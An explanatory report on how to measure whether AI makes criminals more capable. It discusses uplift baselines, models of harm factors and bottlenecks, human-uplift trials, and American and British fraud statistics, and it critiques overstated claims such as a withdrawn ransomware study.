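# Does AI make criminals more capable? Illusory uplift, real uplift and how to tell them apart

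## What does it mean for AI to make criminals more capable?

Uplift is the difference between what a person or group can do with access to AI and what they could do without it. The term is common in AI safety research, which usually applies it to people who mean harm, such as fraudsters, hackers or would-be weapon makers. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone has been able to ask a chatbot for a persuasive letter or working code. Newer systems, called agents, use software tools to carry out the steps of a task themselves, whereas a chatbot leaves the human to act on its answer. Police forces, AI companies and criminologists have tried to find out how much chatbots and agents add to offenders' abilities.

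Their answers seem to conflict. INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, drew on a survey of 36 African member countries and reported that AI was enabling 55% of the continent's reported cybercrime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied more than 100 million posts on criminal forums and chat channels and found very little real disruption. Low-skilled offenders got less from AI coding tools than from the ready-made scripts they already had. AI had made the most difference to social media bots, the manipulation of search results and some romance scams, all of which offenders had automated long before.

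Both findings can be right because they answer different questions. INTERPOL's figure is the share of crimes in which AI played some part. Hughes and colleagues asked whether AI had changed who can commit these crimes and how the trade in them works. Spell-checkers have probably been used on many fraudulent letters, but few people would say they were responsible for the fraud. According to the Thai news site RYT9, in *อินเตอร์โพลเตือน AI ทำให้ภัยคุกคามไซเบอร์รุนแรงขึ้น*, INTERPOL's head of information security, Bjørn Watne, told CNBC in October 2026 that AI mainly adds speed and scale to techniques criminals already had.

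### Uplift against a baseline

Uplift is by definition a comparison. Nobody can observe the same offender at the same moment both with and without AI, so researchers compare groups. In a randomised trial, they give AI to a randomly chosen half of the participants and use the other half as the baseline. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who tested novices on biology tasks, count as uplift only what people with AI achieve beyond what others achieve with the ordinary internet. The baseline for real offenders is broader and includes search engines, older AI models, ready-made tools and what criminologists call cybercrime-as-a-service, a market where buyers with little skill rent both the software and the labour to run it.

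Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, called this comparison marginal risk, which they defined as the risk that a technology adds to what existing technology already makes possible, given the defences already in place. They applied it to AI models that anyone can download, and found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they reviewed lacked some part of the comparison. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had had good tools for years, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because the new models let non-experts make images that once took skill with Photoshop.

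How much AI appears to help criminals depends on the baseline. Someone who wants to know what AI has done to crime should compare the present with a world without AI. A company deciding whether to release a new model is more likely to compare it with the previous one. Suppose five successive models each raise offenders' success by 15% over the model before (an invented figure). Each release looks tolerable when compared with the previous model, even though the five together have doubled offenders' success relative to a world without AI.

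The word "uplift" is also used in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some organisations reserve it for dangerous tasks, others apply it to any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. The paper prefers the neutral phrase "treatment effect" because "uplift" presumes an improvement. This is a fair point, since AI can also slow people down or mislead them, in which case uplift is negative.

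Once the baseline is settled, there are two common ways to state a result. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no difference. The percentage-point difference is the rate with AI minus the rate without it. The cases in this table are invented.

| Case | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Percentage-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
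| A scam email leads to a payment | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2 | 0.01 |
| A novice completes a hacking exercise | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 |
| A novice completes an easy exercise | 80% | 90% | 1.13 | 10 |

A writer can describe the change in the first row as a doubling, which sounds like a catastrophe, or as a rise of a hundredth of a percentage point, which sounds like nothing. How much it matters depends on the number of attempts. Over ten million emails, it means a thousand more victims. In the last row, the ratio is small partly because a success rate that starts at 80% can't rise by a factor of more than 1.25, yet the failure rate has halved.

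The choice of outcome can change the figures just as much. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten beginners to make bacteria produce proinsulin, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished, a ratio of 3. After a second attempt, the count was four with ChatGPT and three without it, a ratio of 1.33. With only ten participants, neither ratio is strong evidence of how much ChatGPT helps.

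### Four factors of harm

Success at a task is only one ingredient of the harm that crime does. A rough accounting has four:

total harm = number of offenders × attempts per offender × chance of success × loss per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of cyberattacks on this pattern, from amateur phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to espionage by states. It separates two kinds of uplift. Volume uplift is the total number of attempts with AI divided by the total without it, so it combines the first two factors. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Multiplying both uplifts by the change in average loss gives the change in harm.

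With the AI of autumn 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine models, most of all in phishing. No single factor drove the increase in all of them. These numbers are structured guesses. Nine human experts supplied the estimates for one scenario and language models simulating experts supplied the rest, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact values. The two apparent falls in harm arose partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Breaking harm down into factors is more useful than the totals, because anyone who makes a claim about AI and crime then has to say which factor has changed.

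Most kinds of evidence cover only one or two of the factors. Official fraud statistics come closest to measuring the whole product, but they include only what victims report, and nobody can split the total back into its factors. Studies of criminal forums provide evidence on how many offenders there are and how they spend their time. Experiments with deceptive messages measure the chance of success at one stage of a crime, such as getting a click or a reply. Trials in which novices attempt hacking or laboratory work measure a person's chance of completing a set task. Criminology helps explain why attempts end without a payment and what limits the number of attempts.

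The factors also affect one another, which can mislead an observer. Suppose 100 offenders make one attempt each, and 10% succeed. AI raises their success rate to 12% and draws in 100 beginners who would not otherwise have tried, 2% of whom succeed. Everyone involved has become more capable, and the number of successful crimes has risen by 40%, from 10 to 14, but the average success rate has fallen from 10% to 7%. Anyone who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that AI had made criminals less capable.

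### A chain of probabilities

When a crime has several steps and the offender must complete them all, the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. Suppose a break-in to a computer network takes four steps, with invented chances of 90%, 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the intruder has completed the previous step. The whole attack then succeeds 5.4% of the time. If AI made the first step certain, the total would rise to 6%, a relative increase of 11%. No tool could add more by improving that step, because it already worked 90% of the time. Making the last step certain instead would raise the total to 18%.

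Improving a single step can multiply the chance of success by at most 1 divided by that step's current chance of success. Murray and colleagues used similar reasoning when they didn't ask their experts about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success, since raising that to 100% would be a relative increase of at most 18%.

Even modest help can be harmful. If AI raises the success rate of each of the three weaker steps by a fifth, to 60%, 48% and 36%, the attack succeeds 9.3% of the time, which is 73% more often than before. AI may also help an intruder succeed by making attempts easier to repeat, even if each attempt is no more likely to work. If each attempt has a 5.4% chance of success and attempts are independent, ten tries give a 43% chance of at least one success and fifty give 94%.

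### A chain of capacities

Other crimes work more like a production line, where each stage can handle only so much. Suppose a fraud gang sends 100,000 messages and gets 500 replies, and 50 of the people who reply agree to pay. If the gang's bank accounts can receive only 20 payments in total before the banks close them, it completes only 20 frauds.

Suppose this gang uses an AI to write better messages, which triples the replies to 1,500. At the same rate of persuasion, 150 people are now willing to pay, but the gang still completes only 20 frauds. The accounts are the bottleneck, meaning the stage whose capacity limits the number of completed crimes. Ten more accounts of the same kind, each good for one payment, would have helped the gang more than all the extra replies.

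Stolen bank passwords in the United States seem to have been a case of this. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued that emptying the account is the hard part of the crime. A bank can reverse a transfer made with a stolen password, so the thief needs a money mule, often an unwitting one, to accept the transfer and send on a payment that can't be reversed. When the bank takes back the first payment, the mule loses the money. Their paper *Phishing and Money Mules* concluded that recruiting mules, not stealing passwords, appeared to be the true bottleneck. This reasoning relies on American consumer protection and on payments that banks can reverse. Banks can't reverse cryptocurrency payments, so the bottleneck may be elsewhere when victims pay that way.

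Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, drew a similar lesson from phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in phishing reports from 2022 to 2023, despite the release of ChatGPT. An industry group that tracks phishing recorded a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. So writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that offenders may instead have been slow to adopt the new tools.

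Bottlenecks also shift. *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, treats cybercrime as entrepreneurship, in which offenders look for ways round whatever limits their growth. If the invented gang finds accounts for 60 payments, it completes 50 frauds with its old messages and 60 with the AI's. The better messages, which made no difference before, now bring in ten more victims.

The two chains help clarify the suspicion that AI mostly adds noise to crime, producing more attempts but the same success. "The same success" can mean the same success *rate* or the same *number* of successes, and a count of attacks can't distinguish the two. If offenders send three times as many messages at the same success rate, volume uplift is 3 and efficacy uplift is 1. Harm triples even though offenders are no better at deceiving people. If the number of successes stays the same because the accounts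 have run out, the extra 200,000 messages really are noise. They clog inboxes and spam filters but take no more money from victims.

### From a test score to a completed crime

Many disputes about AI and crime come from mistaking one kind of measurement for another. The easiest thing to measure is how well a model does on a test by itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute does this for hacking by estimating the longest task a model can complete alone with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. The institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

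How well a person does with the model is a separate question. People ask the wrong things, fail to spot errors or give up. They may also run into safeguards, the refusals and filters that developers build in. A trial therefore has to measure the person and the model together. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) did this and found generally insignificant uplift among people who attempted whole attacks with a chatbot's help.

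Then offenders have to adopt the tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect them to do so if it cuts costs, lets them work at a larger scale, requires little skill or gets past defences. They thought AI-written phishing met all of these conditions, yet they saw little adoption at the start of 2025. To complete the crime, an offender who has adopted the tool must still deceive a victim, receive the money and keep it out of the bank's reach. Evidence at one of these levels makes the next more plausible but doesn't establish it.

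### Illusory and missed uplift

People can misjudge uplift in two opposite ways. One is to be misled by illusory uplift, an apparent gain in criminal capability that disappears once someone checks the baseline, the method of counting or the final outcome. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that recites facts about dangerous pathogens, which looks alarming until one finds the same facts on the open web. A count of crimes "involving AI" can be mistaken for a count of crimes caused by AI if nobody asks how many would have happened anyway. The invented gang's tripled replies also look like a large gain, but the gang received no extra payments.

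Missed uplift is a real gain that a study or a statistic fails to detect. This can happen when the task is too easy. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their laboratory exercise was too easy, since most of the people without AI could complete it, though with some help from the staff. A task can also be too hard. In the hacking trial, nearly everybody failed the more difficult attacks, with or without AI, and a test that everybody fails can't register a moderate improvement. A small sample can also hide a real gain. If a trial's confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with its data, runs from a slight loss to a doubling, the trial has not shown that AI makes no difference.

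Believing in an illusory gain wastes money and police time on the wrong stage of a crime, such as detecting AI-written messages when the gang is limited by its supply of accounts. If a gain is missed, a real weakness goes unguarded.

A trial's results can also be correct but out of date. The hacking trial, published on 28 May 2026, used the chatbots of 2025. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to an AI agent built on models available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Because the agent worked almost alone, against systems that nobody was defending, this result does not measure uplift in people or overturn the earlier finding about people with chatbots. But a reader who assumed the May report described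 what novices could do in May would have been badly misled.

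## Do official fraud figures show an effect of AI?

If AI had made fraudsters much more capable, their victims should be losing more money, and official statistics might show the increase. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints that the public sent to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and is the first edition to count those related to AI. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with total losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) carried the label "AI related", and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

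| Type of crime | All losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363m | $13m | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

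Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a boss or supplier, often from a hacked email account, and trick a company into sending them money. Only 1% of losses from this fraud are labelled AI-related, although fluent writing and cloned voices should help criminals commit it. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to AI-related "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble.

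These figures put a rough limit on how much AI could have added to losses. Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion from their 2024 total of $16.6 billion. If none of the $893 million in AI-related losses would have happened without AI, they would explain about a fifth of that rise. AI's true contribution is presumably smaller, since people fell for fake investments and romance scams long before chatbots existed.

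But this limit holds only if the label covers all the losses in which AI played a part. If those losses were really nearly five times the labelled figure, AI could in principle account for the whole rise.

### What the AI label counts

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when the information in the complaint mentions AI. The definition doesn't require anyone to establish that the offender used AI.

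The label therefore misses some uses of AI. Someone who has exchanged messages with a romance scammer for six months can't tell whether a chatbot drafted them. The FBI suggests that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. Fake video is easier to spot. The FBI describes fake job interviews in which the speaker's lips move out of step with the voice. Because the label depends on what people notice, it probably covers clumsy video more often than fluent text.

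It can also include cases in which the criminal used no AI. A swindler who promises returns from an AI trading program may have written every message by hand, but the victim will still mention AI in the complaint. This could matter a good deal, because most of the AI-related money went into investment fraud, and between 74% and 83% of it involved cryptocurrency, depending on which of two tables in the report one uses. Other victims may guess that they were dealing with a machine.

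Because victims can fail to mention AI or mention it wrongly, very different rates of AI use can produce almost the same count. In a hypothetical country with 100,000 fraud complaints, 10% of the frauds involve AI. If a fifth of those victims mention AI and 0.2% of the other victims mention it wrongly, 2,180 complaints are labelled as involving AI. If instead only 1% of the frauds involve AI, half of those victims mention it and 1.7% of the others mention it wrongly, the total is 2,183. Most of the labels are right in the first case, but they miss 80% of the AI frauds. In the second case, about three-quarters of the labels are wrong.

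Journalists have read the figures in opposite ways. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million in investment losses as confirmed AI-assisted fraud, which is more than the definition supports. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That would be true if the only errors were missed cases, but false mentions of AI could make the count too high.

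Average losses can also mislead readers about whether AI lets criminals take more from each victim. The average AI-related complaint involved about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699, but much of that gap comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, one of the costliest types per complaint, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints and only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud the gap shrinks to 22% ($145,000 against $118,500), and in romance fraud it reverses, with an average of $30,400 for AI-related complaints and $40,100 for the whole category.

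No one can yet use this label to measure growth either, because IC3 did not record it in 2023 or 2024. Analysts can only check whether crimes that AI might be expected to help have grown. Government impersonation is a good candidate, since a cloned voice or a well-written official letter would help the impostor. Complaints about it rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses nearly doubled. Only 260 of the 2025 complaints mention AI, which is under 2% of the increase. Victims fooled by a really good voice clone wouldn't know to mention it, so the low number doesn't rule AI out, but it gives no support to the idea that AI drove the rise.

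The phishing figures are even harder to interpret. Complaints fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, from 298,878 to 191,561, while losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. Someone could cite the losses as evidence that AI has transformed phishing, or the complaints as evidence against it. Over the same two years, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. A seventeenfold rise in one age group while the total fell looks more like a change in how people file complaints, or how IC3 sorts them, than a change in what criminals did.

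### Who reports a scam

Complaint figures leave out victims who never file a complaint. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) also reached those victims by surveying a nationally representative sample of 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026 about the previous year. It defined a scam as deceiving someone into losing money, and excluded identity theft and card fraud unless the criminal had personally tricked the victim.

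About 6% of the adults Gallup surveyed said a scammer had taken money from them in 2025, which corresponds to about 15 million people. Gallup estimated total losses of about $68 billion by multiplying the estimated number of victims by the average loss of $4,371. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received reports of about $16 billion in fraud losses for the 2025 fiscal year, less than a quarter of Gallup's estimate.

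The $68 billion estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. Across all the scams in the survey, including those that hit another member of the respondent's household, the median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578, so a few very large losses strongly affect the total. The headline of Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives $15.9 billion in reported scams and much higher estimates of upwards of $500 billion a year.

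Gallup also asked whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake, meaning a fake image, video or voice of a real person. Respondents said yes for 12% of scams, more than five times the share of IC3 complaints with the AI label. Part of the difference is probably that Gallup asked people directly, whereas the FBI looks for a reference to AI in what they reported. IC3 also takes complaints about crimes other than scams, such as ransomware, stalking and stolen data.

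The 12% figure comes from 472 respondents, some of whom were describing what happened to someone else in their household, and its margin of error is up to 5.2 percentage points. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. Taking 12% of $68 billion to estimate that AI scams cost Americans $8 billion would also be a mistake, because it assumes that AI scams cost the same on average as other scams.

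What the survey adds most usefully is a measure of how many scams never enter the federal data. Victims had reported only 13% of them to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The proportion depended heavily on the sum:

- 3% of scams that cost less than $125
- 11% of scams that cost between $125 and $1,999
- 20% of scams that cost $2,000 or more

Only 59 respondents described a scam that had reached a federal agency, so the percentages are uncertain. If they are roughly right, a large scam is almost seven times as likely to appear in the federal data as a small one, and complaint data will give a distorted picture of any change AI causes. The invented cases below use Gallup's reporting rates for the smallest and largest losses.

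| Case | Scams under $125 | Scams of $2,000 or more | All scams | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 230 |
| AI triples the number of small scams | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 290 |
| AI turns half the small scams into large ones | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 315 |

In the second row, the number of scams has doubled, but complaints have risen by only 26%. In the third, the number of scams hasn't changed, but complaints have risen by 37%. An analyst who relied on complaints would conclude that scams had increased more in the third row than in the second.

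Victims' willingness to report can also change. If they went from reporting 13% of scams to reporting 16%, perhaps after a publicity campaign, complaints would rise by 23% with no increase in crime. Complaints would still show the direction of change in fraud if the reporting rate were low but steady, but nobody has yearly figures for the rate to check this. News coverage of AI scams could plausibly raise both the reporting rate and the number of victims who mention AI.

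### British bank records

Victims are much more likely to tell their bank than the police. In the Gallup survey, victims had reported 55% of scams to a bank or other financial institution. Bank records should therefore miss fewer cases than police records, and Britain's are unusually detailed.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) collects confirmed cases from the trade body's member banks and payment firms. The part most relevant to AI is authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. Losses came to £576.4 million in 2025, which is 19% more than in 2024 but slightly less than the £583.2 million of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The figures here all come from the 2026 edition because UK Finance revises earlier years when members correct their data, so comparing its 2025 total with the previous edition's 2024 total would give a false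 growth rate.

The total conceals two opposite movements.

| Type of APP fraud | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | £109.4m | £171.7m | £158.1m | £221.5m | +40% |
| Purchase | £51.1m | £64.1m | £98.7m | £118.1m | +20% |
| Advance fee | £22.2m | £32.1m | £35.3m | £58.4m | +65% |
| Romance | £17.8m | £30.9m | £31.8m | £39.2m | +23% |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £90.9m | £137.3m | £67.9m | £55.5m | −18% |
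| Invoice and mandate | £68.8m | £56.7m | £43.1m | £41.3m | −4% |
| Other impersonation | £55.8m | £77.5m | £37.2m | £36.9m | −1% |
| CEO fraud | £4.8m | £12.7m | £11.9m | £5.6m | −53% |
| Total | £420.7m | £583.2m | £484.0m | £576.4m | +19% |

In the top four types, victims pay the person they mean to pay, but the goods, investment or romance is fake. Each of these types reached its highest losses since the series began in 2020. In the bottom four, the criminal pretends to be someone the victim has reason to trust or obey, such as a bank, a supplier or the head of the company. Combined losses from these four have halved since 2021. The report's foreword describes losses from all four as record lows, but CEO fraud losses were lower in 2020. The number of CEO fraud cases did reach its lowest in the series in 2025, at 197.

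The bottom half of the table doesn't show the rise we would expect if AI had mainly helped fraudsters with impersonation since 2023, by letting them clone voices to phone as the bank or the boss and use chatbots to imitate a supplier's emails. Another series in the report also shows no sign of a surge in fraudulent calls. Scams that began with a phone call or text message fell from 45% of APP losses in 2022 to 28% in 2025, though some of that fall may come from worse records, since the share of losses with no known origin grew from 4% to 24%.

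If AI mainly helps with long conversations, fake shops and persuasive adverts, it should increase investment, purchase and romance fraud. That forecast would have been more accurate, because all three grew. Hughes and colleagues, in their study of criminal forums, found that AI had made some difference to romance fraud. British romance fraud cases rose from 2,325 in 2020 to 6,335 in 2025, while the average loss fell from about £7,700 to £6,200. One might expect more victims and smaller average losses if software let each offender keep up more conversations at once.

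It could also result from victims reporting sooner or banks stepping in earlier. Romance cases had already risen by 41% between 2020 and 2021. The number has grown every year since, and faster in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before. AI may therefore have added to the growth, but the records contain nothing that would show whether it did.

In a joint foreword to the report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say that AI helps offenders personalise and automate their attacks. The report's data neither confirm nor contradict this, because no table records whether a criminal used AI.

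Several other things changed during the same years, and each could explain part of the pattern.

Bank controls are the most direct explanation for the fall in impersonation. British banks check whether the name on the receiving account matches the name the customer typed, and show warnings before the money leaves. UK Finance notes that these measures can stop someone who wrongly believes they are paying their solicitor. They do little for a customer who trusts a fraudulent investment firm, because the name matches and the customer ignores the warning. Such controls would reduce losses in the bottom half of the table but not in the top half, regardless of what criminals were doing with AI.

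The contrast with the United States fits this explanation. American losses from business email compromise, which includes much the same crimes as British invoice and CEO fraud, rose by 10% in 2025, according to the FBI. British losses from invoice and CEO fraud fell by 15%. Criminals in both countries could use the same AI, so the difference suggests that local conditions had more influence than the technology. This evidence is weak, because the definitions differ and American losses had dipped the year before.

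Reimbursement rules also changed in October 2024, when banks became required to repay most victims of APP fraud for domestic payments of up to £85,000. This should reduce losses by giving banks a stronger reason to block suspicious payments, but it should also increase recorded losses because victims have more reason to report them. The increase in reporting may be large for purchase scams, where the average loss is £671 and victims might previously have accepted the loss. Victims got back 62% of purchase-scam losses in 2024 and 78% in 2025.

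The domestic rules may have encouraged offenders to ask for payments abroad, which the rules don't cover. International APP losses rose by 40% in 2025, to £69.6 million. But these losses had already almost doubled in 2024, when the rules were in force for only the last three months, so the rules can't be the whole explanation.

UK Finance attributes the growth in investment scams to fraudulent adverts and social media posts, and reports that 66% of APP cases begin online. The trade body has an interest in blaming online platforms, since it wants technology companies to share the cost of fraud with its members, but it could still be right. Its explanation is also compatible with an effect of AI, because the adverts may be AI-generated. The records include where a scam began, but not how the criminal made the advert.

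Timing also makes the figures harder to interpret. Banks record an investment or romance scam when they confirm it, which can be years after the first message. Some losses in the 2025 figures came from scams that began before good chatbots were widely available.

### From a total to a cause

Fraud totals can be used to rule out bold forecasts. For example, a prediction that cloned voices would overwhelm British bank customers by 2025 was wrong, at least for completed thefts. Totals can also be used to limit claims about the size of an effect, as with the $893 million, if the label is reliable. They are much less useful for detecting a moderate effect.

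American losses were growing quickly before generative AI could have had much to do with it, and there has been no obvious break in the series since. IC3 recorded $4.2 billion in 2020 and $10.3 billion in 2022, an increase of about $3 billion a year. ChatGPT appeared at the end of that period. Over the next three years losses grew by about $3.5 billion a year, which is slightly faster in dollars but much slower in percentage terms.

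If all $893 million of the losses labelled AI-related in 2025 were new, total losses would have grown by 20% that year without AI, instead of 26%. Annual growth has ranged from 21% to 64% since 2020, so a difference of six percentage points would not stand out in the totals, even though it would mean that victims lost nearly a billion dollars more in a single year.

Better controls can also hide an increase in fraud caused by AI. British losses from the impersonation of police and bank staff fell by 18% in 2025. AI may have had no effect while better controls cut losses by 18%. But losses would fall by about the same amount if AI made criminals 50% more successful against any given level of defence and the controls stopped 45% of the thefts that would otherwise have gone through (1.5 × 0.55 = 0.825). Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison group that faced the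 same controls but not the same AI.

Records of failed attempts would also help, but UK Finance doesn't publish them for APP fraud, where it counts a case only when the victim has lost money. For unauthorised fraud, where the criminal makes the payment without the account holder's consent, it publishes the value that banks prevented. That figure rose by 11% in 2025, to £1.68 billion, while losses fell by 5%. Criminals had tried to steal more money than the year before, which the losses alone would not show. The same could be true of impersonation scams, but the published figures would not reveal it.

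All these data stop at the end of 2025, so they include no fraud committed with the AI agents of 2026. If those agents are now persuading people to put money into false investments, some of the victims will not find out for years.

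## How reliable are published claims about the share of crime that uses AI?

Official statistics rarely record whether an offender used AI, so most published percentages come from security companies, industry surveys and the journalists who report on them. These figures vary widely. The FBI's AI label covers about 2% of complaints. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, reported that 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, involved AI.

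Some published figures are index scores, not shares of crime. Faridi (2026) reported in *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged to Enable Crypto Crime and Other Illicit Financial Activities* that TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, had scored AI use in crypto crime at 54 out of 100 on its own index, up from about 28 in 2024. The company puts that score in a band it calls "emerging". Readers could mistake the score for a finding that 54% of crypto crime uses AI.

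### Totals for all fraud under an AI headline

A headline can attribute to AI a figure that describes all fraud. *AI-assisted fraud costs US financial firms $5.47 per dollar lost* (Randall, 2026) reports on a survey of 319 fraud professionals in the United States and Canada by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud-prevention services. According to the article, $5.47 is the total cost to a US firm of each dollar of fraud of any kind. Respondents estimated that criminals had used AI-generated techniques in about 19% of US fraud losses. By that estimate, roughly four-fifths of the losses behind the headline did not involve AI, and the article gives no separate cost for AI-assisted fraud. The figure was already $4.00 in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

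Describing Gallup's $68 billion estimate as the cost of AI fraud is the same mistake, because respondents mentioned AI in only 12% of scams.

Researchers have also cited figures for phishing in general as figures for AI-generated phishing. Siegel and colleagues wrote that AI-generated phishing emails had increased by over 1,000% since 2022. They cite a press release from the security company SlashNext. Its title gives a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT, but doesn't restrict that increase to emails written by AI.

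### The withdrawn ransomware paper

The claim about ransomware came from an April 2025 working paper by two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. They attributed 2,272 of 2,811 attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminal groups.

That definition is very loose because it counts every attack by any group classified as using AI. If one member of the LockBit gang had once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 815 of LockBit's attacks in 2024 could have been counted. The wording also grew stronger. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to groups that use AI, but the executive summary says AI "drives" them. By September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) was describing the attacks as powered by AI and saying that criminals were deploying systems that could run whole campaigns autonomously.

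The evidence that these groups used AI at all was weak. The footnotes for four of the eight groups cite general advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Those four groups account for 1,707 attacks, three-quarters of the supposed AI total. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the gangs, objected that CISA's reports never mention AI. The footnote for Akira cites a web page warning that the gang was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but the 314 Akira attacks included in the total took place in 2024. Only FunkSec's footnote cites a report whose title describes the group's ransomware as AI-powered. FunkSec carried out 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the 2,811.

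Siegel and colleagues present their total, 2,811, as the number of ransomware events they recorded, but it is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks in their table of the top ten "AI associated" groups. Eight of those groups carried out the 2,272 attacks. The remaining 539 were by two gangs, Play and Medusa, that appear in the table but not in the paper's list of groups using AI. The percentage is therefore the eight groups' share of attacks by ten groups that Siegel and colleagues selected for their association with AI. It would not measure the share of all ransomware that involved AI even if every label were right.

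Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* notes that the paper cited malware that had been inactive for years. The paper gives WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in late 2025 after what TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* describes as widespread criticism from experts. It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

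No better figure replaced the withdrawn one. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont, who pointed out that companies that respond to break-ins still find the familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is good evidence that AI hadn't changed how intruders get in, but weaker evidence about whether they used AI for other work, such as writing code or negotiating with victims. Beaumont's conclusion that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing" therefore goes further than this evidence supports.

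### How much malicious email does AI write?

Email is easier to study because researchers can examine the messages. The email security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago analyzed hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025, AI wrote 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise messages.

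The difference between spam and business email compromise matters because much spam is merely advertising, while business email compromise costs American companies billions of dollars a year. Coverage soon dropped the distinction. TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* claimed in its headline that AI generates "almost all of your junk mail". OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents with a summary labelled as AI-generated, combines the two categories and claims that AI generates the majority.

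Nobody can tell for certain from reading an email whether a person wrote it. The researchers assumed that people wrote nearly all emails sent before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and counted any of those that a detector attributed to AI as a false alarm. They also generated emails with AI to see how many the detectors caught. They tried three detection methods and based the published percentages on the most precise one, describing the results as conservative.

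Detector error can change an estimate a great deal. The share of emails that a detector flags has two parts:

share flagged = (true AI share × share of AI emails caught) + (true human share × share of human emails wrongly flagged)

Suppose AI wrote 30% of the emails in a collection, and three companies examine it with different detectors. All the figures here are invented.

| Detector | AI emails caught | Human emails wrongly flagged | Share flagged as AI |
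|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.5% | 15% |
| Moderate | 80% | 2% | 25% |
| Loose | 95% | 25% | 46% |

The companies could publish figures that differ by a factor of three even if they agreed on all the facts. False alarms distort the figures most when AI use is rare. If AI wrote only 2% of the emails, the loose detector would flag 26% of them.

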